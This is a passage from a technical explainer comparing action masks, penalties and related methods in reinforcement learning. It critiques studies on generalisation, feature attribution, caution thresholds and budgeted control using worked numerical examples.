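A masked dispatcher never sends a four-core job to a server with two free cores, because the mask blocks that action even if the dispatcher's network ignores free cores. Ignoring them does no harm while the mask is present and correct, but it could matter if someone removes the mask or if different actions become feasible after training.

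### Two agents for the same highway

Sayegh and colleagues tested this with their roadside computers. They trained two PPO agents with the same network design, learning rate and reward, and five random seeds for each. One agent had a mask, while the other could pick any host and received a fixed penalty for picking an infeasible one. Training covered 2 to 5 hosts and 5 to 30 vehicles on 20 kilometres of road.

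A host is infeasible if it lacks the processor capacity, memory or disk space that a vehicle's task needs. When a task has to migrate because its vehicle has moved, the host it is leaving is infeasible too. The reward for a feasible choice depends on how evenly it spreads the load, how near the host is, and whether the vehicle is heading towards it.

The masked agent settled at a reward of about 280 after 500,000 steps, while the penalised agent settled between 240 and 250 after about 900,000. The penalised agent's share of infeasible choices fell from a peak of about 65% to 3%. Its reward includes the penalties for the remaining infeasible choices, so the gap of 30 to 40 points overstates how much worse its feasible choices were.

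The researchers then measured which inputs influenced each agent and tested both under conditions absent from training. The penalised agent relied more on the inputs that determine feasibility and performed better under the new conditions. Sayegh and colleagues conclude that a masked agent learns faster but learns less about the constraint.

### How Shapley values divide the credit

To measure each input's influence, they used *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates the method with a parliament of 100 members. Two parties have 49 seats each, a third has 2, and a vote needs a majority to pass.

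Suppose the parties join a coalition one at a time, and the party that completes the majority gets the credit. A party's Shapley value is its average credit over all six possible orders. Any two parties together have a majority, so the second to join always gets the credit. Each party comes second in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of one third, including the party with 2 seats.

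For an agent, the players are the inputs, and the outcome can be the probability of an action. Suppose the dispatcher chooses server B with a probability of 0.3 when all inputs are hidden, 0.6 when it sees only the free cores, 0.4 when it sees only the distance, and 0.8 when it sees both. The free cores add 0.3 if they are revealed first and 0.4 if they are revealed second, or 0.35 on average. The distance adds 0.1 or 0.2, or 0.15 on average. Free cores therefore get 70% of the credit for the total increase of 0.5.

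Sayegh and colleagues sorted the inputs into two groups. The feasibility group contains the vehicle's current host, the task's demands, and each host's identity and free capacity. The other group contains the vehicle's position, speed and heading, its distance from each host, and each host's load. They then added up the absolute Shapley values in each group. The feasibility group's share of the total was 0.519 ± 0.056 for the masked agent and 0.597 ± 0.027 for the penalised one.

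### What a share of 60% means

The penalised agent's share is about what we would see if every input had the same influence. The state contains six numbers per host and ten others. According to the researchers' list, the feasibility group has four of the six numbers for each host and four of the other ten. With five hosts, that makes 24 of 40 inputs, or 60%. The measurement is therefore better evidence that the masked agent relied disproportionately on the other inputs than that the penalised agent concentrated on feasibility.

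The grouping of inputs is also debatable. Load counts as an input that affects only the quality of a choice, yet a heavily loaded host usually has little free capacity. An agent that learned to avoid loaded hosts would often respect the capacity limit, but relying on load would lower its feasibility share. Sayegh and colleagues acknowledge that some inputs could fit both groups and suggest repeating the analysis with other groupings.

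Overlapping inputs cause a further problem, because computing a Shapley value requires an assumption about what the network would do if some inputs were hidden. Beechey and colleagues describe two common ways to fill in the hidden inputs: with typical values, or with values that are likely given the visible inputs. Suppose the network uses only free capacity, but free capacity can be worked out exactly from load. Load gets no credit if the hidden inputs are filled in with typical values. With likely values, either input alone provides as much information as both, so load gets half the credit even though the network doesn't use it.

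The two shares also have wide ranges, which overlap slightly because the masked agent's extends up to 0.575 and the penalised agent's down to 0.570. The paper doesn't specify whether these ranges describe variation between seeds or between states. If they are standard deviations over the five seeds, a gap this large between the shares would arise by chance about once in 30 comparisons.

Even a large and certain difference would not show that an agent had learned the rule. An agent that always preferred the fullest host could have a high feasibility share, because the measure ignores the direction of the influence. Free capacity is also useful to a masked agent for reasons unrelated to refusals, such as keeping room for later tasks. A more direct test would be to lower one host's free capacity from just enough to just too little, keep every other input the same, and see whether the probability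 of choosing that host drops.

### When the feasible set shifts

Sayegh and colleagues' second piece of evidence comes from two changes to the set of feasible actions after training. In the first, they divided the same total capacity among more hosts, which makes tasks harder to place. For example, five hosts with 8 cores each can run ten 3-core tasks, but eight hosts with 5 cores each can run only eight, although both setups have 40 cores in total. In the second, they added vehicles.

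With up to six hosts, the masked agent assigned a slightly larger share of requests than the penalised agent. From seven hosts on, its share fell sharply, while the penalised agent's declined more gradually. The masked agent also did worse when there were many more vehicles than in training.

The paper does not report whether the mask stayed on in these tests, which affects how to interpret the results. If it was on, the agent could not have chosen a full host, so it must have either dropped requests that a host could have taken or filled the hosts in a way that left too little room for later tasks. Either would be poor planning under unfamiliar conditions, not a failure to recognise a full host. If the mask was off, the agent may have kept choosing full hosts, which an operator could prevent by leaving the mask on.

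Adding hosts also increases the network's input, from 40 numbers with five hosts to 52 with seven, but a standard network of this type accepts a fixed number. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers dealt with this. If they used the common solution of reserving empty places for extra hosts, penalised training would have taught the agent to avoid those places, while masked training would not have directly corrected their scores. The agents would then treat the new hosts differently for reasons unrelated to capacity.

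The test with more vehicles avoids this problem because the state describes only the vehicle making a request, however many are on the road. This makes it the better evidence that the penalised agent handles heavier demand, although the question about the mask applies here too.

Which agent adapts better should also depend on what changes. Suppose server B in the dispatcher example shrinks from six cores to three. An exact mask adjusts at once, because it is computed from the current capacity. The penalised agent adjusts only if it has learned to compare the job's size with the free cores and that comparison still works at capacities it rarely saw. But both agents may have learned to keep B free for four-core patient jobs, which B can no longer run. Neither the mask nor knowledge of the capacity limit corrects that habit.

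Masking has the advantage when the rule itself changes. If the hospital approves server C for patient records, the designer can edit one line of the feasibility test. The penalised agent would keep avoiding C until it was trained further, because nothing in its input has changed.

### Taking the mask away

A simpler way to find out what a masked agent has learned is to remove the mask and watch. Two studies did this and got very different results. Huang and Ontañón removed the mask from their agents in the strategy game μRTS, and Zabounidis and colleagues report what happened to theirs in Craftax and MiniHack when the exact mask was unavailable. The table shows average scores, with a range where the researchers tested several networks:

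| Task | With the exact mask | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| μRTS, 4 × 4 map | 40 | 33.5 |
| μRTS, 10 × 10 | 40 | 25.9 |
| μRTS, 16 × 16 | 40 | 17.3 |
| μRTS, 24 × 24 | 40 | 17.4 |
| Craftax | 30.4 to 45.6 | −0.9 |
| Craftax-Classic | 18.9 to 20.4 | −0.9 to −0.8 |
| MiniHack Corridor-5 | 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.1 to 0.3 |

The μRTS agents had clearly learned something about which units they could command. On the largest map, with the mask removed, they sent about 151 of their 200 orders to squares without a usable unit, so roughly a quarter reached one. Random picks would reach a usable unit less than once in 200 steps. Agents trained on the same map without a mask scored at most 0.5, so training with a mask and then removing it worked better here than training without one.

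But the network could achieve this without recognising a usable unit. The base never moves, and the worker travels between it and the nearby resources, so a network that gives high scores to those few squares, whatever is on them, will often be right.

*Strategies for Using Proximal Policy Optimization in Mobile Puzzle Games* (2020) reports a result closer to the one in Craftax. In it, an agent with a hard mask quickly earned high rewards, but its training broke down after about 1.5 million steps. The network had put all its probability on an infeasible action, so once the mask removed that action, none of the remaining actions had any probability. The trained agent played worse than random choice and tended to try infeasible actions first.

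### Why the Craftax agents fell so far

One difference is that the Craftax mask covered all 43 actions during training, while the μRTS mask left some choices open, such as the type of order and its direction. The μRTS agents therefore had to learn those choices from experience, and they kept that knowledge when the mask was removed.

Wasted steps are also less dangerous in μRTS than in Craftax, where a character that stands around can die. If only a quarter of a μRTS agent's orders reach a usable unit, it still harvests, but more slowly.

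Infeasible actions in Craftax have no penalty, so choosing them cannot by itself push the score below zero. Each health point the character loses lowers the score by 0.1, and each achievement adds at least 1. A character that loses nine health points and achieves nothing therefore scores −0.9. The agents' scores had a spread of 0.0 across seeds, so they must have failed this way almost every time.

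The network's bias towards "descend" explains only part of this. During the first 200 million frames, masked agents' networks gave "descend" a probability of about 0.3 to 0.5 in states where it was infeasible. If that were the only problem, the agents would have chosen other actions at least half the time and would probably have managed an easy achievement occasionally. Other infeasible actions may have taken up most of the remaining probability.

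The mask used in the test is another possible cause. The score of −0.9 appears in a column for agents that use a mask *predicted* by their own network. Agents trained only with the exact mask never learned to predict one, and an appendix gives this as the reason for their collapse. Elsewhere, the paper presents the same result as the effect of removing the mask. If an untrained predictor supplied the mask, it may have blocked correct actions that the agent would otherwise have chosen. The score would then reflect both the bad mask and what the agent failed to learn.

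The Craftax result therefore shows that these agents depended on a correct mask, but it is weak evidence about how they would behave without any mask.

### Similar features for a corridor and a staircase

Zabounidis and colleagues explain the dependence by comparing the features from which the network computes its logits between states where an action is feasible and states where it is not. They use the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the two lists of features rise and fall together and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

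Under masking, the correlation stayed at about 0.8 or higher. When the researchers also trained the network to predict which actions were feasible, the correlation fell to about 0.4. They argue that nothing in masked training pushes the network to distinguish the two kinds of state, so its features for a corridor and a staircase remain similar. The difference was smaller for "descend" during the first 200 million frames, when the correlation was 0.75 to 0.85 with a mask alone and 0.65 to 0.7 with the extra training.

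The network may contain the information even if the correlation is high. If 255 of its 256 features were the same in both places and one were high only on staircases, the correlation could be close to 1, yet that one feature would be enough to identify where "descend" works. Researchers could test for this by freezing a masked network and training a simple classifier on its features. If the classifier succeeded, the network would contain the information but not use it to lower the scores of infeasible actions.

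A low correlation does not always have the same cause either. In agents trained without a mask, the correlation for "descend" fell to about 0.3. Zabounidis and colleagues attribute this to valid action suppression, in which the network learns to avoid the action almost everywhere, rather than to an understanding of when it is feasible. But their appendix describes an agent trained without a mask and with feasibility prediction, whose correlation fell from about 0.75 to 0.3 as "descend" was recovering. The features may therefore also separate because the agent has learned where the action works.

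### Training the network to predict the mask

As a remedy, Zabounidis and colleagues propose *feasibility classification*, which adds a small output to the network for each action to estimate the probability that the action is feasible in the current state. Training compares these estimates with the exact mask and adds the prediction error to the usual PPO loss. Because the extra outputs use the same features as the policy, reducing the error forces those features to distinguish a staircase from a corridor.

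After training, the agent can replace the exact mask with its own predictions, allowing every action whose estimated probability of being feasible is above 0.5. The predictions were about 99% accurate, but with 43 actions, about a third of all states would contain at least one error if errors were independent. An error is harmless if the agent would never choose the action anyway, but it could ruin the run if it blocks the only way down to the next floor.

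The researchers therefore weighted each error by how much it would change the policy. Using predicted masks, their largest network scored 43.2 with this weighting, compared with 21.2 with a standard loss that concentrates on difficult examples but ignores the policy.

The table compares the weighted version with the other agents in Craftax:

| Network | No mask in training or use | Exact mask in both | Classifier added, exact mask in use | Classifier added, predicted mask in use |
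|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 26.9 | 30.4 | 28.7 | 28.6 |
| Recurrent | 36.7 | 38.3 | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| Hybrid | 43.9 | 45.6 | 48.8 | 43.2 |

The classifier makes up for losing the exact mask; the same networks scored −0.9 without the classifier. But agents trained without a mask did about as well as those using predicted masks, so a long enough unmasked training run is also sufficient if the only aim is a high score without an exact mask. In a separate test, agents trained with the classifier but no mask matched those trained with the exact mask when both used predicted masks, so training with the exact mask had not improved the predictions.

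A classifier has other advantages. Masked training avoids the early delay while the agent relearns rare actions. Engineers can also inspect the classifier's predictions for states where it blocks a feasible action, and correct those errors. Zabounidis and colleagues suggest using a classifier for robots that train in a simulator, where feasibility can be computed exactly, and then work in places where it cannot.

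The classifier can also help when the exact mask remains available. It raised the hybrid network's score from 45.6 to 48.8, but the other two networks did not improve, so the benefit may depend on the type of network.

### Lowering infeasible scores through the loss

A mask leaves the scores of infeasible actions without direct correction only because of how policy-gradient training uses it. By contrast, MuZero, a program that learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, plans by searching through possible moves and masks illegal ones only in the actual position, not in the positions it predicts during the search. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) explains that this works because the network soon stops predicting actions that never occur in its training games.

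MuZero trains its policy to copy the move probabilities that the search produces. An illegal move has a target of zero, so every update pushes its probability down. But MuZero does not fully learn to avoid illegal moves. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) found some in its search for the board game Gomoku, such as placing a stone on an occupied point.

Designers can add a similar push to PPO. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* proposes adding a term to the loss, equal to a weight λ times the total probability that the network gives to infeasible actions. Unlike a penalty in the reward, this term does not require the agent to try infeasible actions, so the agent can learn about them while a mask keeps it from choosing them. The term also corrects all the infeasible actions in a state at once. The program has to compute it from the probabilities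 before masking, because masking sets the probabilities of infeasible actions to zero.

In the dispatcher's starting state, the five infeasible actions have a total probability P of about 75%. The extra term lowers each infeasible action's logit by p(1 − P) times λ times the learning rate, where p is that action's probability. For "slot 1 to A", p is 0.49, so the logit falls by about 0.12 times λ times the learning rate.

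With this formula, the correction almost disappears when the network is badly wrong. If P is 99.99%, for example, 1 − P is 0.0001. In the mobile puzzle game, where the network had put all its probability on an infeasible action, the term would have had no effect. A designer could penalise −log(1 − P) instead, which makes the correction proportional to p alone.

The job-shop paper uses the extra term only for the fixed rules of the factory, such as the order of operations. For machine breakdowns it uses an ordinary mask, because it treats them as outside events that the agent gains nothing from learning to predict. The paper never tests whether the term teaches the agent the rules. It compares an agent with a mask to one without, whose infeasible choices the program replaced with random feasible ones. The masked agent learned more steadily and finished with a higher reward, but this doesn't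 show how it would act without the mask.

*Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) did test agents without their masks, also in μRTS. It first examines naive masking, which applies the mask when sampling actions but not when updating the policy. The paper proves that the naive update differs from the masked one by a term that acts on infeasible actions, and concludes that naive masking effectively teaches the agent to avoid them. This term lowers the probability of infeasible actions after a better-than-expected result but raises it after a worse-than-expected one. If the agent's expectations are accurate, the two effects cancel on average, so naive masking may teach avoidance less reliably than the paper suggests.

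From this analysis, the researchers develop a combined method that improves the masked policy while lowering the probability of infeasible actions. They consider the naive update equivalent to this method. They also propose a reweighting method, in which the masked policy chooses the actions, but the update improves the unmasked policy and reweights each result to account for the difference between the two policies. The reweighting method performed best even after the researchers removed the mask. They recommend it for most tasks and the combined method for more complex ones.

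Lowering infeasible probabilities directly may bring back the problem that masks are supposed to prevent. If the loss pushes "descend" down in every corridor, the shared features can also push it down on the staircase. The mask doesn't help there, because walking and other actions are also feasible, and the loss has not lowered their scores in the same way. Feasibility classification avoids this direct effect by making its predictions through separate outputs. Designers can detect such suppression by recording an action's probability the first time it becomes feasible, as Zabounidis and colleagues do in their training program.

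## How each treatment changes priorities and caution

A dispatcher that leaves cores idle to avoid penalties may pass over a large job that would have fitted. Much of this caution comes from uncertainty, because the less reliably an agent can tell whether an action will work, the more the penalty for failure affects its choices.

### The threshold for trying

Suppose a dispatcher can send a server one of two jobs. The small job gives a reward of 1 and always fits. The large job gives a reward of 3 but fits only with probability p, because the memory use of the running jobs fluctuates and the dispatcher cannot observe it exactly. If the large job doesn't fit, the server rejects it and the dispatcher receives a penalty of L instead of a reward.

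Trying the large job has an expected reward of 3p − L(1 − p). This is more than the small job's 1 only if

p > (1 + L) / (3 + L).

The last two columns of the table show what the dispatcher does when p = 0.6:

| Penalty L | Tries the large job if p exceeds | Choice at p = 0.6 | Average payment from jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrestricted) | 0.33 | large | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.50 | large | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.75 | small | 1 |
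| 17 | 0.90 | small | 1 |

With L = 5, the dispatcher avoids all refusals at p = 0.6 but gives up 0.8 points of payment per decision. Whether that is sensible depends on how much harm a refusal actually does. If the designer chose 5 only to speed up learning, the lost payment is wasted.

Before a masked dispatcher chooses a job, the mask shows whether the large one fits. The dispatcher takes the large job whenever possible and the small one otherwise, for an expected reward of 3p + (1 − p), or 2.2 at p = 0.6. It gets more reward than the others and never fails, but only because the mask supplies information that they lack. If all the dispatchers could observe the free memory exactly, p would be 0 or 1 in every state, and well-trained agents would make the same choices under every treatment in the table.

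Even when the state contains enough information to tell whether the large job fits, a neural network may not separate the states where the job fits from those where it doesn't. Then p is the share of similar-looking states in which the job fits, and the penalty makes the agent avoid the job in all of them, including those where it fits.

The threshold also depends on what happens after a refusal. If the dispatcher can immediately send the small job instead, and the lost time doesn't matter, the agent loses only the penalty L on a failed attempt. The threshold then falls to L/(2 + L), which is 0 for L = 0, 0.33 for L = 1 and 0.89 for L = 17. An unrestricted agent (L = 0) therefore loses nothing by trying the large job first, while an agent facing a large penalty is almost as cautious as before.

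The same arithmetic applies to language models trained to answer a question or decline. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) explains that a fixed penalty for wrong answers sets a fixed confidence threshold. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 9 and declining earns 0, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a similar scoring rule but warns that the rule provides only an incentive and doesn't ensure that the model can estimate its own chance of success.

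Trained models often follow such thresholds poorly. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites one experiment in which models declined about equally often whatever the stated penalty, and another in which training produced a model that always declined. The formula gives the best response to a penalty, but a real agent may be more or less cautious than that.

### What a masked agent ranks first

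The mask also changes how the network ranks the two jobs. In states where both fit, training raises the large job's logit above the small job's, because the large job earns a higher reward. Where the large job doesn't fit, the mask leaves its logit out of the update, so masked training never teaches the network to rank the small job first.

If an operator removes the mask, the dispatcher still chooses the large job, even where p is far below 0.33. At p = 0.2, that choice earns 0.6 per decision, while the small job would earn 1. An agent trained without a mask or a penalty would have learned to send the small job at that value of p.

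A masked network learns how good each action is when it is available, while an unmasked network learns how good each action is on average, including the times when the environment rejects it. Both rankings are correct for the conditions in which the agent trained. But an engineer who reads a masked agent's raw logits as its priorities might conclude that the agent is reckless, although its training never included the risk of rejection.

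With unmasked agents, an engineer can make the opposite mistake and assume that an agent treats an action as risky because it rarely chooses it. For example, Zabounidis and colleagues found valid action suppression in Craftax, where unmasked agents avoided "descend" even on ladders. An engineer can distinguish suppression from caution by testing the agent in states where the action is sure to succeed. A cautious agent that recognises these states will take the action, while an agent with a suppressed action will not.

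Feature attributions don't show whether an agent is cautious either. Sayegh and colleagues' penalised agent relied more on inputs such as free capacity, but an agent can use those inputs to leave a wide margin or to fill every server exactly.

### Keeping away from the cliff

Random exploration is a second source of caution, and it can make an agent cautious even when the agent knows exactly which actions are harmful. The classic example is the cliff grid in Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*. The Farama Foundation's software version, *Cliff Walking*, has 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and must reach the bottom-right one, and the ten squares between them are the cliff.

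The agent loses 1 point for each move. If it steps off the cliff, it loses 100 points and returns to the start. The shortest route runs along the edge and takes 13 moves, while the route along the top row takes 17. In the textbook's experiment, the agent takes the action it estimates is best 90% of the time and picks one of the four directions at random the other 10%.

The textbook compares two value-based methods. Q-learning learns the route along the edge, and Sarsa learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid. The methods differ in one term of the update. Q-learning uses the highest estimate in the next state, while Sarsa uses the estimate for the action the agent chooses next, even if that action is a random step off the cliff.

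At each square beside the cliff, the agent has a 2.5% chance of randomly stepping down. If the agent loses another 10 points on the best route from there, the square's value under Q-learning is −10. Its value under Sarsa is about 2.6 lower because it includes the chance of falling, which means losing 100 points plus 13 for starting again.

An agent that walks past all ten cliff squares has about a 22% chance of falling, which loses it at least 22 points on average. The route along the top avoids this risk and takes only four more moves. Sarsa learns this route, which is better for an agent that sometimes moves at random, and it scores higher than Q-learning during training. Q-learning learns the shorter route beside the cliff, which would be better if the agent never moved at random.

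The extra caution disappears if the agent explores little enough. If it chose randomly in 0.1% of steps instead of 10%, it would lose about a quarter of a point on average at the edge, too little to justify the detour. Both methods end up with the shortest route if the designer gradually reduces exploration towards zero. If training stops earlier, the agent may keep taking the detour even after the designer switches exploration off.

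A mask would keep the agent from stepping off the cliff even when it chose at random, so Sarsa would have no reason to avoid the short route. Removing the penalty would also weaken the reason for the detour, because a fall would then waste only the moves already made. On average, falls would lower the return by about 2 points per journey, less than the four extra moves to the top row and back would.

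PPO resembles Sarsa in this respect, because it estimates the returns of the policy it is following, including its random choices. DQN resembles Q-learning. Any difference in caution between a masked PPO agent and a penalised DQN agent could therefore come from the treatment of infeasible actions, from how the learning method handles exploration, or from both.

Chance can make a learner cautious even without harmful actions or penalties. *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (2022) proves that, under some conditions on the payoffs, a learner comes to prefer a guaranteed payoff to a risky one if it usually picks the action with the highest estimated payoff and explores less over time. When bad luck lowers its estimate of the risky action, it rarely tries that action again, so the estimate stays too low. It soon corrects an estimate that good luck has raised, because it keeps choosing the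 action. An exact mask removes one cause of this bias, since refusals no longer make the large job's payoff vary.

### Caution behind a fence

Masked agents can also learn to stay away from constraint boundaries if the designer rewards them for keeping many actions available. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani and colleagues tested this on a small grid with a cliff. The agent cannot step off the edge, and it earns an entropy bonus for spreading its probability over many actions.

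In open squares, the agent has four moves to choose from, so the entropy bonus can reach ln 4 ≈ 1.39 times its weight. Next to the fence it has only three, and the maximum falls to ln 3 ≈ 1.10 times the weight. If the weight is 1, the maximum bonus is about 0.29 lower beside the fence, which gives the agent a reason to avoid the edge even though it cannot fall.

As the weight of the bonus increased, the agent's most likely route moved further from the cliff and took longer. With only the bonus and no penalty for moving, an agent that started on the left went to the top-left corner and stayed there instead of crossing to the goal.

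This kind of caution can be useful because a mask limits only what the agent chooses. If a gust of wind or a faulty motor changes the action afterwards, a policy that stays away from the edge has more time to recover. Massiani and colleagues tested this with a simulated pendulum, which started upright and failed if it tilted more than 90°. The agent earned more reward for tilting the pendulum towards 40°, but the motor was too weak to hold it there. Agents trained with a larger entropy bonus kept the pendulum closer to upright and withstood stronger disturbances.

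The pendulum agents had a failure penalty of 90 and no mask. The penalty deterred them from states where a fall was inevitable, and the bonus kept them further from those states. Simulated one-legged robots with a penalty of 500 also failed less often when disturbed if the bonus was larger. But some of these robots learned to stand still and collect the reward for staying upright.

The penalty and the entropy bonus also work against each other. Without a mask, infeasible actions contribute to the entropy bonus, so any fixed penalty becomes too small if the bonus is large enough. A designer who increases the bonus therefore has to increase the penalty with it.

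### Bearings that cost less once they fail

Penalties and masks can also lead an agent to very different maintenance plans. *Planning or Learning* tested this in a simulation of six machine bearings with one repair crew. At each step, the agent can service one bearing or wait. Without service, the bearings fail after 515 to 2,803 steps, and a run lasts 8,000 steps. Operating a working bearing costs 1 per step, a service costs 25, and the researchers varied the failure cost from 100 to 10,000.

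They compared ordinary agents with two modified versions. The first multiplied the failure cost by ten during training only. The second had a mask that blocked waiting whenever any working bearing had less than 25% of its life left. A planner that treated every failure as forbidden served as a reference. The table shows averages over three seeds, with each serviced bearing repeating its original lifetime:

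| Method | Failures (cost 1,000 each) | Total cost | Failures (cost 10,000 each) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.1 | 25,330 | 1.2 | 54,780 |
| PPO, tenfold penalty in training | 3.9 | 28,033 | 1.5 | 55,429 |
| PPO, mask on waiting | 2.3 | 54,924 | 1.1 | 73,921 |
| DQN | 6.0 | 13,534 | 5.7 | 66,856 |
| DQN, mask on waiting | 5.0 | 40,928 | 4.3 | 83,458 |
| Planner | 0 | 49,176 | 0 | 49,176 |

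At a failure cost of 1,000, the mask prevented more failures than the tenfold penalty, but it doubled the total cost. DQN almost never serviced a bearing. With only three seeds, small differences are unreliable. When serviced bearings got random new lifetimes instead, PPO agents with the tenfold penalty had slightly more failures than those without it (5.6 versus 5.3).

The researchers suggest that DQN neglects maintenance because of discounting. With γ = 0.99, an agent effectively looks about 100 steps ahead, but even the shortest-lived bearing lasts 515 steps. Discounted over 515 steps, a failure that costs 1,000 counts as only about 6, less than the 25 for a service. They call this explanation plausible but unproven, and raising γ to 0.999 made almost no difference.

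Discounting cannot be the whole explanation, because the agent does not have to decide 515 steps ahead. It observes each bearing's remaining life and can wait until failure is imminent, when discounting hardly reduces the cost of failure. Letting the bearing fail at that point saves 25 for the service and about 99 in discounted operating costs, since a failed bearing costs nothing to run. With γ = 0.99, a perfect agent would therefore let bearings fail when failure costs 100 but service them when it costs 500 or more.

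The saving on operating costs has a much larger effect on the undiscounted totals in the table. If the agent never services anything, the six bearings run for a combined 7,534 steps before failing. With 1,000 added for each failure, the total is 13,534, exactly the same as DQN's. The planner keeps all six running, and the operating costs alone come to almost 48,000. On undiscounted totals, never servicing the bearings therefore costs less than the planner's schedule unless a failure costs more than about 6,940.

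The researchers also chose the final version of each agent by its total cost in test runs. When a failure costs less than 6,940, this method favours a version that neglects the bearings over one that maintains them perfectly. It may also explain why the tenfold penalty seemed to have so little effect. An agent trained with a tenfold penalty on a failure cost of 1,000 gets the same rewards as an ordinary agent trained with a failure cost of 10,000, but the first group of PPO agents had 3.9 failures and the second had 1.2. The main difference is that the researchers selected the first group's final versions using a failure cost of only 1,000.

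With a penalty of 10,000 per failure, neglect scores worse than the planner's schedule, yet DQN still let nearly all the bearings fail. One possible reason is that random exploration prevented most failures during training. Even at its lowest exploration setting, DQN picked a random action in 5% of steps, and six of the seven actions are services, so random choices alone would service each bearing about once every 140 steps. DQN may therefore have underestimated the danger it would face without exploration, whereas on the cliff, random actions make the agent overestimate that danger.

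The mask in this experiment imposes a rule of thumb rather than a feasibility constraint. Waiting is always possible, and it is often the right choice when a bearing still has 20% of its life left. The mask's effects therefore don't show how a mask that blocked exactly the infeasible actions would change caution.

The rule also leaves the agent free to service the wrong bearing. An agent that always serviced the bearing that triggered the mask would need about 65 services per run and have no failures, at a total cost of about 49,600. The masked PPO agents must have averaged at least 190 services per run to reach their total of 54,924. Most of their extra cost compared with the planner therefore comes from servicing the wrong bearings, not from having to act early.

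### A fixed budget and a fixed price

In the insulin experiment by Mguni and colleagues, when a penalty of 0.1 per unit replaced the hard budget of 40 interventions, the number of interventions more than doubled and blood sugar control improved slightly. Each additional percentage point of time in range took about 7.6 extra interventions.

The treatments also led to different priorities. The simulator offers long-acting insulin and fast-acting insulin for quick corrections. The masked agent used its entire budget on long-acting doses. The penalised agent used both types, with 29.8 fast-acting and 52.8 long-acting doses, and delivered 17% more insulin in total.

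Under a limited budget, a dose used now is unavailable later, which favours doses with a lasting effect. A fixed penalty is the same for the tenth dose as for the eightieth, and at 0.1 both were evidently worth taking. The penalised agent still had a slightly lower return, −28.99 compared with −28.27, which Mguni and colleagues attribute partly to the penalty for extra interventions.

Which agent was more cautious depends on the risk in question. The masked agent used less insulin, but it also used all of its budget. The penalised agent could not observe the limit and went far over it. Neither agent let blood sugar fall below range, partly because both had the same separate safety check. A higher penalty might have brought the penalised agent close to 40 interventions, but the researchers tested only one penalty level.

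The study's inventory task shows the opposite effect. Agents ordered stock over 100 periods with a budget of 60. Ordinary PPO met 98.6% of demand. Adding a Lagrange multiplier that penalised every proposed order cut orders from 68 to 40 per run and the share of demand met to 61.5%. The penalised agents ordered so cautiously that they ran out of stock, and their return was lower for all five seeds.

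In the diabetes task, the PPO agents with a multiplier also gave too little insulin, keeping blood sugar in range only 11.1% of the time. The penalty was probably not the main cause, because PPO without the multiplier kept it in range only 12.6% of the time. Mguni and colleagues point out that these agents had far fewer learning updates than the more successful ones.

A designer can make the penalty depend on the remaining budget instead. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two ways of reweighting action probabilities. One multiplies an action's probability by e^(−C), where C is the action's predicted future cost. The other, a *barrier*, reduces the probability only if C exceeds a threshold based on the remaining budget. If the predicted cost is 2 and the threshold is 5, then before rescaling, the first rule multiplies the action's probability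 by 0.14 and the barrier does not change it.

In a test environment called SafeDarkRoom, agents under the barrier had a higher average return than agents under the plain penalty (0.769 versus 0.633) and a slightly lower average cost (1.750 versus 1.833). The plain-penalty agents gave up reward to avoid costs that the limit allowed, and were no safer overall.

### When a masked agent is the more cautious one

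If an exact mask and a substantial penalty enforce the same limit, the penalised agent will usually keep a wider margin. It has to allow for uncertain feasibility and for its own random choices, whereas a masked agent doesn't because the mask blocks every infeasible action. An unrestricted agent's margin is between the two when refusals have little effect, because it accepts more failed attempts than a penalised agent but still learns that some are wasted. The evidence for this order comes mainly from worked examples and small grids, since the maintenance and insulin studies changed more than the treatment of infeasible actions.

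The order reverses when the reward for crossing the limit exceeds the penalty. Suppose the designer masks the large job unless it is at least 90% likely to fit. When the job pays 3, a penalty of 17 leads to the same choices. If the payment rises to 30, the penalised agent tries the job whenever p exceeds 18/47, or about 0.38, while the masked agent still waits for 0.9. The mask keeps the same threshold whatever the job pays, which protects a hard constraint but may block valuable jobs when trying one that doesn't fit would do little harm.

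Penalties can also make an agent too cautious if it rarely finds the reward that should offset them. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained language-model agents with a penalty for rule violations. When the agents received no reward for completing the task, success fell to zero for every seed, because doing nothing is the best way to avoid penalties. The penalised agents in μRTS had a task reward but seldom reached it on the larger maps, and most also learned to do almost nothing.

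When Li and Shi combined the penalty with a task reward, agents working in a command line committed 0.66 violations per task instead of 3.71 and took about 13 productive actions instead of 4. They completed about 10% of tasks, close to the 12% for agents with only the task reward. Penalising specific harmful commands made the agents avoid those commands without making them passive. Li and Shi advise against penalising a lack of progress, because an agent can avoid unproductive steps by doing nothing.

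A wide margin hurts performance most when the best permitted action lies right at the limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) includes a navigation task in which an obstacle always stands between the start and the goal, so the best safe move passes close to it. Training on this task worked best with a small penalty for unsafe choices, while a larger penalty worked better for a simulated quadrotor. An exact mask can help more when an agent should use every core, or every dose in a budget, than when its best plans stay far from the limit.

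## When the mask is wrong, too strict or unknown

The advantages of masking depend largely on the mask being exact. But a designer may make a mistake in the feasibility test, use a rule of thumb stricter than the true constraint, or have no test.

### Wrongly allowed and wrongly blocked actions

A faulty mask can allow an infeasible action or block a feasible one. Training can usually make up for a wrongly allowed action, but not for a wrongly blocked one.

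Suppose the dispatcher can send each job to one of three servers. The fast server gives a reward of 1 per job and the slow one gives 0.4. The third is full and rejects every job, which gives a reward of 0. A Q-learning agent starts with an estimate of 0.5 for each server. After each job, it moves the chosen server's estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward, ignoring later rewards.

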